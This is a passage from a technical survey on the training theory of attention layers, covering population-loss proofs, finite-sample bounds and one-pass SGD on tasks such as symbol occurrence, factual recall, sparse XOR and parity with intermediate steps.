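Initialization is one reason training can fail even with infinite data. The starting set in the single-location theorem depends on $k^\star$ and $v^\star$, so nobody can choose a start in it without already knowing the answer. Marion and colleagues acknowledge this and also ran the algorithm from random starts, with gradients from their closed formula. It did not consistently find the right directions with a constant $\lambda$, as the theorem assumes, but it did when $\lambda$ decreased over time. Someone who saw only failures like these on a finite dataset might well have blamed the data.

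There is some reason to think this gap can be closed. Random unit vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, with typical inner products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.05 for the 400 dimensions in their experiment, so a random start lies close to the special set. They leave open whether training is stable enough to stay close. They also replaced the exact gradient with estimates from fresh batches of only five sequences, in 80 dimensions and with a decreasing $\lambda$, and the vectors still converged to the right directions from random starts. They describe the noisy runs as qualitatively similar to the exact ones and leave the empirical loss to future work.

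A change of distribution is another cause. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that their trained layer tolerates several kinds of shift but fails when the covariance of the inputs changes. A short calculation suggests that it fails because its correction for covariance is fixed after training. The average of $y_i x_i$ over a long prompt is close to $\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, so the trained weights have to multiply by $\Lambda^{-1}$ to recover $w$. On prompts with covariance $\Lambda'$, the layer effectively uses $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$ in place of $w$. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix this in the linear layer, though larger transformers with softmax were more robust.

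Positional encodings can cause a similar failure. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, layers with one fixed set of encodings learned the task at the training length of 200 but still had a clear error at lengths from 250 to 400. Layers with random encodings had no clear error at these longer lengths. For random encodings, a corollary bounds the loss at a longer length $T_2$ by a constant times $(T_2/T_1)^2\epsilon$, where $T_1$ is the training length and $\epsilon$ is the loss there. Population training can also settle on a positional shortcut, which a later section covers.

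Simplified architectures have a less obvious effect, because they remove some of the terms that the expectation would otherwise cancel. In the model of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the scores depend only on positions, so attention cannot react to accidental patterns in the tokens even on a tiny dataset. They justify this by training a fuller model, in which the omitted blocks hardly changed. This supports the simplification for their task. But if the full model had been trained on few examples, noise would have appeared in those blocks, so a finite-sample theorem for the simplified model might be too optimistic about the full one.

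All four proofs also require a known token distribution. Under the Gaussian assumption, products of an odd number of factors average to zero, and the loss depends only on angles. If the distribution is skewed, products of three factors can have a nonzero mean, and then the corresponding gradient entries remain nonzero however large the sample is.

### What followed the first theorems

The approach developed between 2022 and 2024. Wang and colleagues credit Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) with the first proof that gradient descent converges globally for a softmax layer on in-context regression. They also describe a 2024 extension by Chen and others to several heads and several simultaneous tasks, which again used the population loss and a special initialization. Li and others (2023) proved an early result with a finite number of examples for a small vision transformer. According to Wang and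 colleagues, it required an initialization near the target pattern, which they consider infeasible in practice. With that restriction, the proof gave a sample complexity, which the population-loss proofs do not.

Wang and colleagues list a sample-complexity guarantee as an open question and do not claim that their theorem extends to finite data. They suggest that analyzing SGD on any of the tasks in this literature would be worthwhile. They also note that, at the time, almost all work analyzing the full training of a transformer used the population loss as the objective.

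Zhang, Zhao and colleagues later proved a sharper $1/t$ rate that covers more tasks. Their experiments, some on real data, showed the predicted convergence in setups that do not exactly match the theory. They still use the population loss. They concede that infinite data is not feasible in practice, but argue that assuming it isolates the optimization problem and that most recent theory does the same. Other researchers have replaced the expectation with a finite sample, but they usually analyze only the first few gradient steps, when the random terms have had little time to feed back.

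## How many examples the first attention updates need

The starting weights do not depend on the training examples, so the first gradient on a finite sample is an average of independent terms. Standard concentration inequalities then bound its distance from the expected gradient. This is why many finite-sample proofs for attention stop after one to three steps. In these proofs, at least one step is usually very large.

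### From a gradient bound to a sample size

Suppose a layer has to pick the one right candidate out of $K$, where the candidates are positions or, if the layer scores symbols, symbols. Let $g_j$ be the expected push on the score of candidate $j$ at the starting weights, and let $\hat g_j$ be its average over $n$ examples. Let $\kappa$ be the right candidate's $g_j$ minus the largest $g_j$ among the wrong ones. If every $\hat g_j$ lies within $\kappa/4$ of $g_j$, the right candidate's average push still exceeds every other by at least $\kappa/2$. One step of size $\eta$ from equal scores then puts the right candidate's score ahead by at least $\eta\kappa/2$. With one token per candidate, the right one receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention if $\eta \ge (2/\kappa)\ln(K/\epsilon)$.

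Bernstein's inequality gives the number of examples. If the push on a single example has variance at most $\sigma^2$ and never lies further than $M$ from its mean, then

$$\Pr\Big(|\hat g_j - g_j| > \frac{\kappa}{4}\Big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\kappa^2}{32\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac{8}{3}M\kappa}\right).$$

The bound has to hold for all candidates at once. A union bound adds up the $K$ failure probabilities, and the sum is at most $\delta$ when

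$$n \ge \left(\frac{32\,\sigma^2}{\kappa^2} + \frac{8M}{3\kappa}\right)\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

The number of examples needed depends on the number of wrong candidates only through the logarithm. For $\delta = 0.01$, going from ten candidates to ten thousand raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5. The gap $\kappa$ has a larger effect, and it is often tiny because uniform attention gives each candidate only a small share of the mass. If the gap halves and the noise stays the same, the first term quadruples.

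After the first step, the weights depend on the sample, so a proof about the second step must handle that dependence. One can draw new examples, bound the error for every set of weights the first step might have produced, or rewrite the second gradient in terms of quantities that do not involve the trained weights.

The direction of an attention update improves gradually with more data, which a union bound misses because it treats success as all or nothing. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) derives an exact formula for the query weights after two gradient steps. The cosine between these weights and the signal direction approaches 1 at the rate $1/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ measures the amount of training data. One would expect this rate if the update is a fixed signal plus random noise whose squared length is inversely proportional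 to the number of examples.

### Detecting a symbol in a word

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) applies the approach above to a small language task. The alphabet has $d$ symbols, and a word is positive if it contains a target symbol $s$, which the learner does not know. The symbols are independent and uniform. Word length is random and unbounded, with mean $d-1$, which makes exactly half of the words positive.

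The order of the symbols does not matter here, so the layer ignores positions. It has one attention score $\alpha_i$ and one output weight $\beta_i$ for each symbol. With $C_i(w)$ for the number of times symbol $i$ occurs in the word $w$, the attention mass on symbol $i$ and the prediction are

$$\gamma_i(w) = \frac{C_i(w)\,e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j C_j(w)\,e^{\alpha_j}}, \qquad f(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i\,\gamma_i(w) - 1.$$

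The correct answer is $+1$ for positive words and $-1$ for the others, and the loss is half the squared error. An ideal layer has $\beta_s = 2$, all other output weights at zero, and a score for $s$ far above the rest.

For feedforward networks, theorists often take a single large gradient step on the first layer and then train the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the same order fails here, even with the exact population gradient. Write $F = \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j$ for the weighted sum before the constant is subtracted. If the target is $i$, a given word pushes the score of $i$ by $(2-F)\,\gamma_i\,(\beta_i - F)$. Adding this up over all $d$ possible targets gives

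$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(2-F)\,\gamma_i\,(\beta_i - F) = (2-F)(F - F) = 0.$$

Whatever the initial output weights are, the first attention step therefore leaves the score of at least one target unchanged or lowers it. If all output weights start equal, no score changes. The average score also remains zero, so a target with a score of zero or less typically receives attention mass of order $1/d$ when it occurs once in a long word. No later choice of output weights can then make the prediction for such a word differ much from the prediction for the same word without the target. For $d \ge 9$, the loss for some target stays above a constant that does not depend on $d$. The constant in the proof is only 1/6912, so the theorem rules out convergence to zero but gives little information about the size of the error.

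Training only one of the two layers also fails. A fixed attention layer would be enough if it had $d$ heads, one for each symbol, but Han and Ghoshdastidar show that on the order of $\sqrt d$ heads are not enough, at least when the output weights are limited in size.

Training works when all weights start at zero and the output layer is trained first, then the attention, then the output layer again. At the start the layer predicts $-1$ for every word, so only positive words produce an error. In positive words, the target has an average share of $2/d$, and each other symbol has $(1-2/d)/(d-1)$. For $d = 50$ these shares are 0.040 and 0.0196, so one step on the output layer makes the target's output weight about twice as large as any other. This difference determines the direction of the attention gradient. With a first step of size $\eta_1$, the gradient on the target's score is of order $\eta_1/d^2$,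 and a single attention step of size about $(d^2/\eta_1)\ln(d/\epsilon)$ puts nearly all the attention on $s$. Training the output layer with this attention fixed is an ordinary least-squares problem.

On a finite sample, the first phase depends on the share of symbol $i$ in a word, counted as zero if the word is not positive. Its expectation is $1/d$ for the target and about half of that for any other symbol, so $\kappa \approx 1/(2d)$. Its variance is at most of order $(\ln d)/d^2$. In the sample-size condition, $\sigma^2/\kappa^2$ is then of order $\ln d$, while $M/\kappa$ is about $2d$. For large alphabets, the $M/\kappa$ term dominates, and the condition becomes $n$ of order $d\ln d$. This term accounts for rare short words in which one symbol takes much of the attention mass.

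The attention step reuses the same words, even though the output weights now depend on them. Han and Ghoshdastidar therefore bound the push word by word, using symbol shares that do not involve the trained weights and whose averages they have already controlled. The push on the target's score is at least $0.07\,\eta_1/d^2$, and the push on any other score is at most $0.02\,\eta_1/d^2$. Under the population gradient, symmetry keeps the output weights of all wrong symbols equal. On the sample, these weights may differ by up to $\eta_1/(200d)$, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.02 is large enough to allow for that.

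For the third phase they draw new words, independent of the attention weights from the first two. Their Corollary 1 then guarantees a population loss of at most $\epsilon$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows, if

$$N_1 \ge C\,d\ln d \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_3 \ge \frac{C\ln d}{\epsilon},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of words for the first two phases, $N_3$ the number of fresh words for the third, and $C$ a constant.

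Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether $d\ln d$ examples are necessary. A learner that eliminates symbols needs far fewer. About a third of random words contain exactly one of the target and a given wrong candidate, and any such word rules that candidate out. For $d = 50$, about 21 words therefore identify the target with 99 per cent probability. At the same confidence, the condition derived above gives about 8,200 words for the first phase. The constants in the proof of Corollary 1, which also covers the attention step, give roughly half a billion. The scaling with $d$ is thus more informative than any number computed from the theorem.

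### Six tasks with 12,500 examples

Han and Ghoshdastidar then compared several training orders on six tasks, with 50 random seeds each. For most tasks they used $d = 50$, 12,500 training examples and 2,500 test examples. The first task was the occurrence task. The next two were variants of it with two unknown target symbols. A word is positive in the OR task if it contains at least one of them, and in the AND task if it contains both. In the even-pairs task, a string of a's and b's is positive if "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. In a simplified in-context recall task, the model has to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The sixth task was the single-location regression from the previous section.

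| Task | Joint training | Attention, then output | Output, then attention | Output, attention, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OR | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AND | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Even pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| In-context recall | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-location regression (test loss) | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

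All entries are averages from random starting weights, and all but the last row show test accuracy. For even pairs, training and testing both used all 2,046 strings of up to ten letters, so its row gives no evidence about new inputs.

On the occurrence task, one output step followed by one attention step reached an accuracy of 1.00 while the training loss was still 0.47. The step sizes explain this. If the weights started at zero, the first output step would set the target's output weight to 1.33 and the others to 0.65. Once attention has saturated, the layer predicts 0.33 for positive words and $-0.35$ for negative ones. The signs are right, but the predictions are only about a third of the intended size, which gives a mean squared error of 0.44. The layer has already learned the selection rule by then, so the third phase only rescales the output. On the OR and even-pairs tasks, the third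 phase is also needed for accuracy.

The AND task is the exception to the pattern. A single head cannot express it, so the model has four. One attention step was not enough to send different heads to different targets, so Han and Ghoshdastidar used 1,250 steps instead. The three-phase plan still reached an accuracy of only 0.93, against 0.99 for joint training, and training the attention alone did about as well, at 0.94. Under joint training, two heads focused on the two targets. Under the three-phase plan, the first head also focused on a target, but the second had an average attention gap of only about 0.4, with large differences between runs. With zero starting weights, all four heads remained identical and accuracy was 0.68. Attention-only training probably works here because some random output weights already favour a target at the start, so the output layer does not need to be updated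 first.

In joint training, the attention gap generally started to grow only after the output weights had separated. On the occurrence task, the gap reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. This supports the order of the phases as a simplified picture of ordinary training. The experiments do not test the $d\ln d$ scaling, because the number of examples was fixed at 12,500, which is 64 times $d \ln d$.

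### Factual recall with overlapping embeddings

The symbols in the occurrence task have exactly orthogonal representations. Language models usually have more tokens than embedding dimensions, so their embeddings must overlap, and an update for one token also affects others. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which the embeddings are random Gaussian vectors of dimension $d < V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Each sequence contains $L$ random tokens, and a trigger vector marks one random position. A fixed one-to-one table maps the marked token to the answer. The layer therefore has to learn both to attend to the marked token and to reproduce the table's $V$ entries.

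Training takes three full-batch steps on the same $N$ examples, with a small step on the value matrix, a large one on the key-query matrix and a large one on the value matrix again. Vural and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 1 for large vocabularies if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{VL^2}}_{\text{signal}} \;\gtrsim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt{L}\,d\,\min(d,L)}}_{\text{gradient noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)}}_{\text{mean bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{Nd\sqrt{m}}}_{\text{MLP noise}}.$$

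The last term applies only when an MLP (a small feedforward network) of width $m$ follows the attention. The theorem also assumes that $L$ is smaller than $V$, that $N$ is at least of order $V\log V$, and that the model has enough parameters to store the table, which for attention alone means $d^2 \gtrsim V$.

The signal is how much the attention step raises the score of marked tokens. It is weak because the first value step stores each correct pair with a strength of only $1/(VL)$. This strength is so small because each token is the marked one in a fraction $1/V$ of the examples, and uniform attention gives it $1/L$ of the mass. The attention step contributes another factor of $1/L$. Gradient noise comes from chance associations between labels and unmarked tokens.

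Mean bias arises because the token vectors have a nonzero average, which gives every sequence much the same common component. If some labels are by chance more frequent in the sample, the update raises the scores of tokens whose embeddings overlap with that component, whether or not those tokens are marked. MLP noise comes from the random fixed weights in the first layer of the MLP. All three noise terms are proportional to $1/N$, so they vanish with infinite data.

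For attention alone, solving the inequality for $N$ gives the requirements below when $V = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, so that $d^2 = V$. They omit constants and logarithms, except the natural logarithm in $V\log V$.

| | $L = 100$ | $L = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ needed to exceed the gradient noise | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| $N$ needed to exceed the mean bias | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| $V\log V$ | 92,100 | 92,100 |
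| Lower bound: learning fails below | 100 | 1,000 |

For short sequences, $V\log V$ is by far the largest requirement. It ensures that every token appears as the marked one at least once, because the layer cannot learn a token's label otherwise. This requirement is unrelated to attention. With half as many examples, about 1 per cent of the tokens would never be marked. The noise terms suggest that the layer could learn to find the trigger from about a thousand examples, long before every token had been marked, but the theorem does not cover that case. At $L = 1{,}000$ the attention requirement is slightly above $V\log V$, and from there it grows with the square of the length.

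A larger embedding dimension can reduce the number of examples needed. With $d = 200$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the mean bias requires only about 35,000 examples. Vural and colleagues also suggest that centring the tokens, for instance with a normalization layer, might remove the mean bias. Gradient noise would then determine how many examples are needed.

The lower bound in the table, $V\min(1, L/d^2)$, applies to any method that uses only noisy versions of the attention outputs at the starting weights and their products. Below this bound, such methods fail with a probability that does not vanish. The two bounds on the attention requirement differ by a factor of 10 at $L = 100$ and 100 at $L = 1{,}000$. Still, the lower bound confirms that overlap between embeddings and shortage of data make each other worse for a wider class of methods than the three-step algorithm.

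In experiments with this algorithm and $L$ proportional to $V$, the number of parameters needed grew as $V^{2.02}$ when the sample grew as $V\log V$. When the sample grew as $V^{1.5}$, the exponent fell to 1.42, close to the predicted 1.32. Vural and colleagues fitted these exponents at accuracies between 10 and 15 per cent, so they describe the start of learning rather than nearly perfect learning.

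### Sparse XOR

The largest published requirement in this group is for a task where no single token carries information about the answer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), the input is $d$ random signs and the answer is minus the product of two of them, whose positions the learner has to find. Each of two heads computes an attention-weighted sum of the signs, and the output is minus the product of the two sums. The attention scores depend only on position, through fixed random encodings of dimension $m \ge (\log d)^4$.

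Attention can be trained first in this model because the output layer already has the right form. The two heads start with opposite query vectors, and one large population step moves each head to a different relevant position. The push towards the relevant positions is of order $1/d^2$, and the push towards any other position is about $\sqrt{(\log d)/m}$ times as large.

For one full-batch step on a finite sample, they prove that $n \ge m d^4$ examples suffice, which is $d^4$ up to logarithms. They compare this with earlier results for feedforward networks, which need on the order of $d^2$ examples for one step and $d$, up to logarithms, for many steps of SGD. The attention layer needs far fewer trainable parameters than those networks, but they don't prove that it needs fewer examples.

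Han and Ghoshdastidar believe that the $d^4$ is an artifact of their proof, and the sample-size condition suggests why. If we know only that the push on a single example is at most of order 1, then $\kappa$ of order $1/d^2$ gives $\sigma^2/\kappa^2$ of order $d^4$. The actual pushes are much smaller. Nearly uniform attention gives every sign a weight of about $1/d$, the sum in the other head is typically of size $1/\sqrt d$, and the overlaps among the encodings multiply the push by about $\sqrt{d/m}$. The push on a single example is then typically of size $1/(d\sqrt m)$, and $\sigma^2/\kappa^2$ is about $d^2/m$. By this rough estimate, attention would need about as many examples as one step of a feedforward network. With exactly orthogonal encodings, the overlaps disappear and the ratio is only of order $d$.

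Their experiments also indicate that $d^4$ is too pessimistic. Training for 20 full-batch steps on 40,000 examples succeeded reliably at every length up to 512, once the encodings had enough dimensions. Even at $d = 16$, $d^4$ would be 65,536 examples.

### A finite-sample bound for a whole run

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, bound the loss over an entire training run. Each sentence in their task contains a trigger word followed by an output word, and it ends with the trigger again. The next word is the output word with probability $1-\alpha$ and a generic noise token with probability $\alpha$. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size and $M$ the number of training sentences. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with gradients rescaled to length one, the population loss satisfies

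$$L \le L_{\text{Bayes}} + \frac{r^2}{\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha) - r} + (V-1)\,e^{-\eta t}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the lowest loss that any predictor can reach. For $M = 2{,}048$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the middle term is only 0.005, whatever the vocabulary or the length of the sentences.

The bound is so good because little has to be learned from the sample. The model uses linear attention, orthonormal embeddings and weight matrices of a prescribed form, so training can only strengthen the right selection rule, and that strength is a single number. The algorithm estimates the noise rate $\alpha$ by counting noise tokens, and the middle term of the bound comes from this estimate.

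Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also trained less restricted models on 2,048 sentences for 100 epochs, with attention weights given by the positive part of each score. Every version they compared did well on new sentences with familiar output words. On output words that had never been answers in training, the prescribed model was still perfect, a version that learned its whole attention matrix did only partly well, and one that learned all its matrices failed. More sentences would not have helped, because only the fully prescribed models handled unseen output words even when trained on the population loss. They also construct a noiseless case in which ordinary gradient descent on the full attention matrix produces a matrix whose cosine similarity to the intended one is only 0.58. A model can therefore reach a small population loss with a different rule from the one in the theorem.

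### From a few large steps to ordinary training

Large single steps make the proofs shorter but require more precise gradient estimates. If the estimated gap has the wrong sign and a size of 0.001, a step of 10,000 gives the wrong candidate a score lead of 10, and softmax then puts nearly all the mass on it. This saturation also makes the gradient that could correct the error almost vanish. Training with smaller steps would recompute the gradient before attention saturated, and the output layer could adjust in between. A sample too small for the large step may therefore be enough for gradual training.

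The step sizes in the theorems are not critical. The plan worked in the occurrence experiment even though both step sizes fell outside the ranges the population theorem requires. After conversion to the loss used in the theory, the output step was 33, above the limit of 24.5, and the attention step was 1,000, below the minimum of 11,700.

Vural and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between early steps and longer training. They trained their attention-only model for 16 epochs with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on minibatches of half the dataset. After one epoch, the number of parameters needed grew with the vocabulary about as the three-step theory predicts. After more epochs on the same examples, the number needed came close to the optimum of one parameter per stored fact. Smaller batches improved the scaling further. The first steps therefore understated what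 the sample could support. The model included normalization layers, which the theory lacks, but these were also present in the first epoch, so they cannot explain the later improvement by themselves.

Early success doesn't guarantee later success either. As attention saturates, the population gradient shrinks, so an error that was harmless at the start may become larger than the gradient itself. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) addresses this for softmax attention on prompts that contain examples of a simple threshold rule. It bounds the error relative to the current gradient and proves that attention concentrates and stays concentrated, but only over a limited interval of training. The interval ends where the paper's estimates stop working, and nothing indicates that training fails after that.

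In softmax attention, the gradient noise often shrinks along with the signal, because each example's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by a factor $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is an attention weight in that example. This makes it easier to bound the noise relative to the signal. But the factor differs between examples, and the few on which attention is still diffuse can dominate the gradient late in training. If they are unusual examples in a fixed dataset, the same ones dominate in every epoch.

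Using fresh data in each phase removes this dependence from a proof, but it also changes the training procedure. In the occurrence corollary, the last phase does not use the words that determined the attention weights, so it cannot compensate for chance patterns in them. Joint training on one dataset adjusts both layers to the same chance patterns at every step. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that the sample complexity could differ considerably between full-batch descent and SGD. For one-pass SGD, it depends on how long the run must be.

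## One-pass SGD and the time needed to find the relevant direction

Among procedures that can run on real data, one-pass SGD is the closest to population training, because its steps follow the population gradient on average. It uses each example only once, so its sample complexity also determines how long it must run.

One-pass SGD can spend much of a run near its starting point. A randomly initialized layer gives the relevant information almost no extra weight, and the population gradient there can be close to zero. Learning speeds up once the layer gives that information noticeably more weight. The theory of one-pass SGD is therefore largely about how long a layer takes to leave its starting point.

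### Overlaps with content and position

Arnaboldi and colleagues study a layer with one head, in which a single vector $w$ of length one serves as both key and query matrix. A sequence has $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, each a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and position $i$ has a fixed encoding $p_i$. The layer first computes one number per position,

$$z_i = (x_i + p_i)^\top w .$$

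The attention layer then applies the softmax to each row of the table of products $z_i z_j$. Its output is a fixed function of the resulting attention weights, such as the sum of the diagonal weights. The correct answer depends on the tokens only through their components $z^\star_i = x_i^\top w_\star$ along an unknown direction $w_\star$.

The overlap $m = w_\star^\top w$ measures how strongly the layer responds to the relevant content, and the overlaps $e_i = p_i^\top w$ measure its response to position. As in single-location regression, Gaussian symmetry makes the population loss depend on $w$ only through these $L+1$ overlaps. For example, with $d = 1{,}000$ and two positions whose encodings are opposite vectors, the loss depends on two numbers, $m$ and $e$, instead of 1,000 individual weights.

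At a random start, both overlaps have random signs and a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. Arnaboldi and colleagues count the escape as complete at weak recovery, when the combined length of the overlaps passes a threshold that does not depend on $d$, such as 0.5. They argue that the remaining alignment never needs more examples than the escape.

Without positional encodings, a differential equation for $m$ describes the run:

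$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \phi(m) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,G(m)\,m .$$

Here $\phi$ is the push from the population gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the expected squared length of the gradient on one example. The last term comes from the rescaling described in the first section. Near the start, $G$ is of order $d$ because the gradient has noise in about $d$ irrelevant directions. If the step size is too large, the last term outweighs the push and keeps $m$ near zero.

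Arnaboldi and colleagues assume that this equation describes SGD. They rely on earlier proofs for related models, which support the assumption when the steps are small enough. For larger steps, they show that the equation's solution stays trapped near zero, but they cannot prove directly that SGD does too.

### The sequence information exponent

How quickly $m$ grows depends on how much information individual tokens carry about the answer. Arnaboldi and colleagues measure this with the sequence information exponent, which is defined using products of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins with $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$ and $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$. Each product has at most one factor per token. The exponent is the smallest positive total degree at which some product, multiplied by the answer, has a nonzero average.

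Suppose two tokens have components $z_1$ and $z_2$ along $w_\star$. If the answer is the sum $z_1 + z_2$, then $\mathbb{E}[z_1(z_1+z_2)] = 1$, so degree one is enough and the exponent is 1. If the answer is the product $z_1 z_2$, both averages of degree one vanish, because $\mathbb{E}[z_1 \cdot z_1 z_2] = \mathbb{E}[z_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2] = 0$ and the same holds for $z_2$. At degree two, $\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2 \cdot z_1 z_2] = 1$, so the exponent is 2. A product of four components has exponent 4.

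For exponent $k$, the push $\phi(m)$ near the start is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. At $m = 0.03$ this is 0.03 for exponent 2 but only 0.00003 for exponent 4. Let $\tau$ be the time the flow $dm/dt = m^{k-1}$ takes to bring $m$ from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant. By the rough calculation in the first section, the accumulated noise has variance $\tau^2\sigma^2/n$ after $n$ examples. Keeping this below $1/d$, the square of the starting overlap, requires $n$ of order $d\tau^2$. This reproduces the rates in the theorem of Arnaboldi and colleagues.

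| Exponent | Flow time $\tau$ | Examples | Value for $d = 1{,}000$, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | $d$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $\log d$ | $d\log^2 d$ | 48,000 |
| 3 | $\sqrt d$ | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | $d$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

For an exponent $k \geq 3$, the general rate is $d^{k-1}$. The theorem treats $L$ as a constant and assumes that $m$ starts with the right sign, which happens in half of all random starts. For exponent 2, Arnaboldi and colleagues also quote $d\log d$, which would be 6,900 here. This is the logarithmic flow time divided by a step of order $1/d$. The theorem's count is higher by a factor of $\log d$ because it uses a step smaller by that factor to control the noise.

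The odd rows do not apply to the softmax layer itself. Without positional encodings, replacing $w$ by $-w$ leaves every product $z_i z_j$ unchanged, so the layer can only learn answers that are also unchanged by this replacement. Odd exponents require a modified layer or an ordinary network that uses the same weights at every position.

Sharing weights across positions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Arnaboldi and colleagues compare a network with one shared vector to one with a separate vector for each position. For the answer $\sum_i (z_i^2 - 1)$, the shared vector needs $L^2$ times fewer steps if each network uses the largest step size that works, and $L$ times fewer if both use the same step size. Simulations at $d = 1{,}000$ agreed with both predictions. But sharing can also prevent learning. For $z_1^2 - z_2^2$, the signals from the two positions cancel in the shared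 vector, while separate vectors can still learn the answer.

### When position wins the race

Positional encodings give the layer another direction in which to move away from its initialization, so they can lower the exponent but never raise it. For the answer $\tfrac43 + \mathrm{He}_4(z_1) + 2\,\mathrm{He}_4(z_2)$, they lower it from 4 to 2, which reduces the number of examples needed in the table from a billion to 48,000. But the layer may then move towards position instead of content. The encodings don't change the global minimum of the loss, but they can create a local minimum where SGD may end up.

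Arnaboldi and colleagues study this using sequences of two tokens, with a table of attention weights as the correct output. This table is a mix of two others, one that depends on the tokens' content, with weight $1-\omega$, and one that depends only on position, with weight $\omega$. At some values of $\omega$, the population loss has both a semantic minimum, where $m = 1$ and $e = 0$, and a positional minimum, where $m = 0$ and $e = 1$.

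In the version with the strongest positional table, the theory predicts a switch at $\omega \approx 0.64$, above which the loss initially falls most steeply in the positional direction. At $\omega = 0.67$, the semantic minimum is still lower, but population gradient flow from a typical start reaches the positional one. Some SGD runs at $d = 1{,}000$ still reached the semantic minimum. Over 64 runs for each value of $\omega$, the share reaching the semantic minimum fell around the predicted switch, and it fell more gradually at $d = 100$.

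A lucky start for $m$ matters less as the dimension grows. Suppose $e$ and $m$ both grow exponentially from $1/\sqrt d$, with $e$ growing at a 20 per cent higher rate. When $e$ reaches 1, $m$ has reached 0.56 for $d = 1{,}000$ but only 0.32 for $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. If $m$ started twice as large as $e$, it would reach 1 first for $d = 1{,}000$ but not for $d = 1{,}000{,}000$.

In this model, noise mainly affects how long SGD takes to find the relevant direction, because it limits the step size. Near the switch and at finite $d$, noise and the random start can also affect which minimum SGD reaches. But the preference for position is a property of the population loss, so more examples would not remove it.

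For some settings of the same task, the semantic minimum is the only one, but the steepest direction at the start still points towards position. The layer first moves that way, slows down in a flat region and then turns towards content. Stopping such a run early would leave a positional rule that further training would have replaced.

### Parity with intermediate steps

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved one of the first sample bounds for a transformer trained on minibatches. In their task, the input is $n$ random bits and the answer is the parity of $k$ secret bits among them, which is 1 if an odd number of those $k$ bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the sparse XOR task of the previous section with $k$ relevant bits instead of two, so no group of fewer than $k$ bits gives any information about the answer. By analogy with the Gaussian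 case, the task has exponent $k$.

The task becomes much easier when the training sequences contain a chain of thought. After the input, each sequence lists the running parity as the secret bits are added one at a time, so secret bits 0, 1 and 1 give 0, 1 and 0. Given the previous token, one secret bit completely determines the next token, while any other input bit agrees with it only by chance. In a batch of 1,000 sequences, such chance correlations are around 0.03, compared with 1 for the right bit. The exponent in effect falls from $k$ to 1 at every step of the chain.

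The model has one attention layer followed by a feedforward network. The attention layer's merged key-query matrix starts at zero. Training follows the same order as in the previous section's occurrence task, with the feedforward network in place of the output layer.

Wen and colleagues prove that a constant number of minibatch steps and about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for perfect accuracy. They also prove that attention saturates, with every attention weight ending within $1/n^8$ of its ideal value. Noise raises the number of examples required to about $n$, but it doesn't change the limit or the number of steps here, because the batches are large enough for the signal to exceed it.

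The theorem requires $k$ to be between $n/\log^5(n/\delta)$ and $n/\log^4(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With natural logarithms and $n = 1{,}000$, the upper end of this range is below one, so the result applies only to very long inputs.

Without the intermediate results, training provably needs a number of examples exponential in $k$, even with a constant number of passes over the data, if the memory available for training is small compared with $nk$. The weights then retain too little information about past examples to identify the secret bits, although the layer is large enough to represent the parity function. In experiments with four layers of four heads each and $n = 30$, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with $k$ without a chain of thought and about linearly with one. In both cases, accuracy jumped when the attention became concentrated.

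### Full attention matrices

Arnaboldi and colleagues use an attention matrix of rank one, $w w^\top$. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) let the rank grow with the dimension $d$. The layer then has to learn a matrix $S$ with $d^2$ entries, which determines the scores $x_i^\top S x_j/\sqrt d$. A fixed layer of the same kind, called the teacher, produces the correct answers.

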